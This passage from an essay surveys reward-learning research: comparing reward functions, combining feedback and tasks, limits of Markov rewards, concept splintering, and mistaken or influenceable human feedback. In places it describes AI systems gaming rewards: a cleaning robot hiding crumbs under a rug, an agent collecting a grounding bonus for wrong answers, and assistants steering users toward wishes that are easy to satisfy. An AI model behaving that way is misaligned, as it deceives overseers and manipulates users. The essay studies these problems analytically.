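| Walk from home to station | 0 | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| Bus from home to office | 5 | 5 | −4 | 0 |
| Train from station to office | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk from station to home | 0 | −20 | −1.9 | −5.5 |

In the second column, for instance, the walk to the station becomes 18 − 5 + 0.9 × (−10) = 4.

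Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and that it bounds the worst possible loss from above and below, up to constant factors. Any other distance with both guarantees must agree with it up to constant factors. Those factors matter because a small distance can still allow a large loss. By the method above, a reward that assigns the bus −1,000 is only 0.21 from the commuter's original reward, on a scale where opposites are 2 apart. But it ranks pacing between home and the station forever above taking the bus, and if she switched to pacing she would lose 5 of the 9 points between her best policy and her worst.

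Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance between rewards can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment. If chance alone decides the next state, for example, an agent can't affect which states it reaches. The STARC distances avoid this problem because each applies to only one environment. One of the two rewards for the train is worth 12 on time and −8 late, and the other is worth 9 on time and 19 late. The distance between them depends on how often trains are late. It is 0 when 10% are late, but 1.99 when half are, which is almost the distance between opposite rewards.

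In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. The distances are less reliable in a continuous environment, where they have to be estimated from samples. For a simulated robot arm, the estimates put four alternative rewards in the right order, but the distance between a reward and its own shaped copy came out as 0.90 when it should have been 0.

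*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) bounds the effect of training a language model on an approximate reward instead of the true one. The bound depends on the average squared gap between the two rewards on the base model's answers. One version of the constant in this bound depends only on the base model and is always finite, but it could be very large if the base model gives some answers a tiny probability.

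A larger gap is that someone who wants to recover an unstated preference has no true reward to compare the learned reward with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest cluster. That is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes, but methods that all assume a noisily rational person could agree on a wrong reward.

### Adding up the evidence

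People reveal what they want in many ways, and a calculus would need a common currency for them. Jeon and colleagues propose treating each kind of feedback as a noisily rational choice from a set of options:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′.

Here c is what the person did, r is a candidate reward, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. The function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, since a reward function can score a path but not a shout or a push. When a person compares two paths, those paths are the options. When they give a demonstration, the options are all the paths they could have shown. When they switch a robot off, the options are to switch it off or do nothing. ψ translates switching off into the robot standing still from then on, and doing nothing into the path the robot was about to take.

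Suppose a robot has to cross a room to a door. Reaching the door adds 5 to the reward, each step subtracts 1, and standing still gives 0. The direct path takes four steps and crosses a rug, and the path around the rug takes six. If the person minds the rug being crossed, crossing it subtracts another 3. With β = 1, the two candidate rewards, with and without the rug penalty, give the following probabilities for what the person does.

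| | Person minds about the rug | Person doesn't mind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the path around, not the direct one | 0.731 | 0.119 | 6.1 |
| Switches the robot off as it sets out across the rug | 0.881 | 0.269 | 3.3 |
| Does both | 0.644 | 0.032 | 20.1 |

The last row multiplies the two above it. A robot that began with even odds would now be 95% sure that the person minds.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two observations are independent once the reward is fixed. If the person avoided the rug both times because they wrongly thought it was wet, the robot has counted one mistake twice. Each kind of feedback also needs its own β. If people hit off switches in a panic, and β for that feedback is only 0.1, the second ratio falls from 3.3 to about 1.2.

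The set of options a person chose from matters just as much, and usually nobody records it. A robot that never moves obeys an instruction not to go into the water, but a person who wanted it to stay still could have said so. Praise and punishment also depend on a comparison. According to studies that Jeon and colleagues cite, people reward a robot for doing better than they expected, so a learner that treats praise as an absolute score will misread it. The type of feedback is also a choice. Someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct its path by hand, which may mean that the whole plan was bad. Jeon and colleagues call this a meta-choice and suggest that robots learn from it too.

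The common formula also lets a robot work out which kind of feedback to request. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine adjustments. A designer still has to specify β, the options and ψ for each new kind of feedback. The researchers warn that a robot with the wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

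### And, or and not

Evidence concerns a single task, but people sometimes want to combine tasks, as when they ask for "somewhere quiet and close to the station". *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) defines the logical operations directly on rewards. "And" takes the smaller of two rewards, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the reward from the sum of the highest and lowest possible rewards.

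Suppose an agent can finish in any corner of a map, and each task gives a reward of 2 for a wanted corner and 0 for any other.

| Corner | Left | Bottom | Left and bottom | Left or bottom | Not left | Average of left and bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

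Earlier methods approximated "and" by averaging the two tasks' rewards, so an agent is rewarded for reaching a corner that satisfies only one task. Suppose each step subtracts 0.1 and the agent is one step from the top left, which satisfies one task, and twelve from the bottom left, which satisfies both. Under the average, the agent gets 0.9 for stopping at the top left and 0.8 for going on to the bottom left, so it stops. Using the smaller of the two rewards instead changes these totals to −0.1 and 0.8, so the agent goes on to the bottom left.

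An agent that has learned two tasks separately usually can't combine them, because for each task it has learned only how good the nearest goal is. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a value for every goal, with a heavy penalty for finishing at a different one. It can then carry out any combination of the learned tasks formed with "and", "or" and "not", without further training.

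The algebra requires all tasks to share the same states, actions and step costs, with no randomness in the transitions and only two possible rewards for finishing. In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) showed that under these conditions a task is fully described by the list of goals it rewards, so the operations reduce to combining lists. They also showed that an agent needs to learn only two tasks, one that rewards every goal and one that rewards none. The original method required six tasks for 16 goals.

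This can fail when actions have random outcomes. Suppose reaching a wanted goal is worth 2 and each step subtracts 0.1. A certain route of ten steps leads to each of two goals, and a one-step shortcut ends at either with equal chance. An agent that wants only one of the goals should take its certain route, which is worth 1, over the shortcut, which is worth 0.9. An agent that is happy with either should take the shortcut, worth 1.9, but it can't discover this by combining the two single-goal plans, because both use the longer routes. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that, in the worst case, every set of goals needs its own policy, and 16 goals have 65,536 sets. The problem may be smaller in practice, since Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that composed policies stayed optimal or very close to it in experiments that relaxed several of the assumptions.

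The rules for comparing rewards also conflict with the rules for combining them. Suppose one reward scores the commuter's journeys for speed, with 9 for the train and 5 for the bus, and another scores them for cost, with 3 and 6. When the two rewards are added, the train scores higher, by 12 to 11. Doubling the cost reward doesn't change which journey scores higher on cost, so EPIC and STARC both treat the original and doubled versions as the same reward. But with the doubled version, the bus has the higher total, by 17 to 15. A calculus that combines rewards therefore has to keep track of their scale, which behaviour often doesn't reveal.

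Developers face this whenever they add up terms in an objective. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose reward was its accuracy, plus a bonus for grounding its answers in retrieved sources, minus penalties for cost, redundancy and excess actions. The sum improved the agent's behaviour, but the developers wrote that such a reward "describes a good agent without requiring one". The agent collected the grounding bonus even when its answer was wrong.

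For example, suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, and grounding an answer in cited sources adds 0.4 whether or not the answer is correct. An agent that is right 60% of the time and never cites sources averages 0.6. One that is right 30% of the time and always cites them averages 0.7. If the developer puts accuracy first and gives the 0.4 only for correct answers, the averages become 0.6 and 0.42, and the first agent ranks higher.

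Adding loss terms works when each term is the negative log-probability of separate evidence about the same task, as in Bayes' rule. But when the terms represent different things the person wants, the sum lets more of one make up for less of another, even if the person wouldn't accept that trade.

### Tasks that no reward can express

All these operations assume that a reward function can express the task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and colleagues, proves that Markov rewards, which depend only on the present state and action, can't express some tasks.

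Suppose an agent can step clockwise or anticlockwise around a grid of four squares. A person wants it to keep circling in one direction, and doesn't mind which. Only two of the agent's 2⁴ = 16 fixed policies are acceptable.

Suppose some Markov reward made those two policies the only optimal ones. Both visit every square, so on each square a clockwise step and an anticlockwise step must both lead to the best possible total. An agent that steps clockwise on three squares and anticlockwise on the fourth therefore always takes a best step, so it is optimal too. But this agent turns back, so no such reward exists.

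Letting one direction score higher than the other doesn't help if both must still score higher than every policy that turns back. If anticlockwise circling is not optimal, changing its step on some square gives a policy that turns back and scores higher.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out to specify when this is true. They discuss one counterexample in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, so no reward can rank one above the other. People could reasonably ignore that case, but the circling agent is harder to dismiss because anyone watching could see it turn back.

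One remedy is to add the direction of the last step to the state. A reward of 1 for repeating that direction then expresses the task exactly. Another remedy is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of Markov rewards can characterise any set of fixed policies, but it doesn't give a procedure for finding how many rewards a task needs.

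Both remedies are easier for a designer than for a learner. A learner that watched people circle in both directions, and could represent only Markov rewards on the four squares, would have to conclude that turning back is just as good as continuing. To do better, it has to know which part of the past matters. If it remembered everything, no two situations would be the same, and it could learn nothing from its examples about the next situation.

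### Concepts that come apart

A reward may also become meaningless when its concepts break down, which Armstrong calls *model splintering*. For example, a chemist can start by describing a litre of gas by its temperature and pressure alone. More accurate equations distinguish one gas from another, so "a litre of gas" then covers several different things. Splintering affects a reward when its concepts divide like this and it has no score for the narrower concepts that result.

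*Reward splintering for AI design* uses happiness as its example. People recognise happiness by features that usually occur together, such as smiling, a sense of well-being and certain chemicals in the brain. Suppose a learner's examples only include people with all three features or none. Those examples show how to score two of the eight possible combinations. They don't show how to score someone who has taken a drug that produces the smile and the chemicals without the well-being.

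A learner can at least notice the problem. Concept extrapolation looks for situations where the learner's candidate rewards disagree, and a reward distance could measure how far apart they are. Resolving the disagreement is much harder. People asked about the drug might give a clear answer, but they might also disagree with each other or realise that they never had a view. "Honour" once named one thing that people cared about but has since split into several, and no rule for extending rewards determines which of them should keep the old value.

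### When the person is mistaken

So far, the person giving feedback has known what the robot did. Suppose instead that someone rates a cleaning robot from a video. The robot sweeps crumbs under the rug, the floor looks clean, and the person gives it 5 points. A learner will conclude that hiding crumbs is worth 5 points if it attributes the rating to what happened, but that a clean floor is worth 5 points if it attributes the rating to what the person believed.

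*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) develops the second approach. It proves that there is no ambiguity about what people value if their beliefs, across everything they observe, vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. Suppose the same person also cares about a vase. If they give 8 points when they believe the floor is clean and the vase is intact, and 5 when they believe the floor is clean but the vase is broken, an intact vase must be worth 3. If every video led them to believe either that the floor was clean and the vase intact, or that the floor was dirty and the vase broken, the learner would know only that a clean floor and an intact vase are together worth 8.

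The method requires a model of the person's beliefs, which we can't infer from the ratings, just as we couldn't distinguish the rational commuter from her anti-rational double by behaviour alone. The paper acknowledges that nobody can describe people's beliefs exactly or even list all the features they care about, so it looks for models broad enough to represent whatever the true one could. False beliefs also aren't the only kind of error. A person who watched the whole scene but gave a high rating out of haste or politeness would mislead this learner too.

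### Learners that steer their own lessons

An agent that acts while it learns can influence the evidence it learns from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. Its running example is a child who asks their parents for career advice.

Suppose the child visits one parent and adopts whatever goal that parent names. The mother would say banking, at which the child would score 10, and the father would say medicine, at which the child would score 5. The mother lives far away, and visiting her lowers the score by 1 under either goal. A child who maximises the final score visits the mother and gets 10 − 1 = 9.

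The journey changes only what counts as success, and it is a bad decision by every standard the child might adopt. A child who asked the father and then became a banker anyway would do the same job without travelling, scoring 10 instead of 9 by the banking goal and 0 instead of −1 by the medical goal.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change the reward function it expects to learn, so the agent can't push the process towards a reward that is easier to satisfy. A process meets the stronger condition of being *uninfluenceable* if the agent learns about its reward only by learning facts about its environment.

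The difference shows up if the mother recommends whichever field is hiring and the father recommends the other one. If each field is equally likely to be hiring, the chance of hearing "banking" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the child can guarantee a goal that is easy to achieve by always asking the mother. In an uninfluenceable version, the right career would depend on facts about the child, and both parents would only report those facts.

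Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* proves that the converse also holds, in expectation, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The paper also proposes a counterfactual remedy: the agent could aim for the reward it would have learned if it had followed some fixed default policy. Its actual behaviour can't change that reward. But the agent must correctly predict what people would have said in a situation that never arose, and it would learn little if the default policy asked few questions.

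These conditions would apply to assistants that ask for clarification. An assistant that chooses its own questions and is scored on satisfying the stated wish has a reason to steer the user toward a wish that is easy to satisfy. For example, it could ask which wood a table should be made of in a way that makes the easiest wood to draw sound attractive.

### Keeping accounts

A developer would also want to know how much of a learned reward came from the examples, the prior or the loss. If everything is explicit, Bayes' rule can measure each contribution exactly, and the contributions add when expressed as base-2 logarithms of odds. Suppose the robot in the room had started with odds of 4 to 1 that the person doesn't mind about the rug. The prior then contributes −2 bits, the demonstration +2.6 and the off switch +1.7. The total is +2.3 bits, or about 5 to 1 that the person does mind.

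For the learner that weighed shape against colour, it is equally clear that the answer for a round red object came from the examples and the answer for a round blue one came from the penalty.

A large network contains no such record. *PoEM* (2026) provides part of one for language models. It scores a set of answers with a target reward and several known rewards, then removes the part of each score that depends only on the prompt. It then fits the target as a weighted sum of the known rewards, with a squared penalty on the weights. A second version uses models trained on the known rewards and doesn't need the rewards. If the target isn't a weighted sum of the known rewards, the method still gives the best approximation under that penalty for the answers it used.

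The weights describe what is in a reward but not where it came from. They can also be ambiguous, like the weights on shape and colour. If the more accurate answers in the sample were always the longer ones, the penalty might split the credit between a reward for accuracy and a reward for length.

Controlled experiments, such as the one with conversations about cheese, give better evidence of origin. But in that experiment the documents and the conversations produced the result together, so their contributions don't simply add up. There may be no answer to what share of the result each one caused, just as there is no answer to what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

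### Is there a reward to recover?

All these requirements assume that people have something like a reward function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges this, arguing that people don't even approximately maximise expected utility, that their preferences may not fit into a utility or reward function, and that preferences may not adequately represent values.

A standard argument about incommensurable values shows how the second point could be true. Someone may find neither a career in law nor a career in music better than the other. If a single number represented the value of each career, the two numbers would have to be equal, so an extra $100 a year for the lawyer would make law the better choice. But most people in this position would still find neither career better.

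One reply is to replace the single reward with a set of rewards. One career is then better than another only if every reward in the set ranks it higher, so a small raise need not decide the choice. This fits the results on multidimensional rewards, and a cautious robot already plans with a set of candidates. But the two sets mean different things, because further evidence should eventually narrow the robot's set to one reward, while there may be no further fact about the person's career choice for more questions to uncover.

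The paper also emphasises that people partly construct their preferences when someone asks about them. A learner can't recover a preference that didn't exist before the question. The most plausible defence is to claim only that a reward function can record settled preferences. For example, people who have never thought about the wood of an imaginary table still don't want a robot to break a vase. When preferences are unsettled, the conditions on riggable learning become more important, because the learner influences the preferences it is trying to learn.

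Combining the preferences of different people is a further difficulty. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that a reward model reduces helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else to one number, along with the psychology and culture of the people who compared the answers. It also cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few reasonable conditions.

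Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward can put A above B, B above C and C above A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three answers the same score, as if everyone were indifferent. Learning a separate reward for each person avoids this error, but someone still has to decide whose reward the system should follow.

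A different objection is that reward is the wrong thing to study. If training doesn't give an agent the goal of getting reward, as Turner argued, then even an exact calculus of rewards might be of little use for predicting what a trained system will do. *Reward is not the optimization target* limits its argument to model-free policy gradient methods, in which reward adjusts the agent's behaviour directly. It doesn't cover an agent like the one in Armstrong's rocket, which takes a reward function and searches for the plan that scores highest.

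For systems trained by policy gradients, a reward function can still describe what people want and serve as a standard for judging behaviour, much as a marking scheme describes a good essay without describing the student's motives. Developers could then use a calculus to check whether two standards agree and to find cases a standard doesn't cover. To find out whether a trained system has adopted a standard, they would have to study the system itself.
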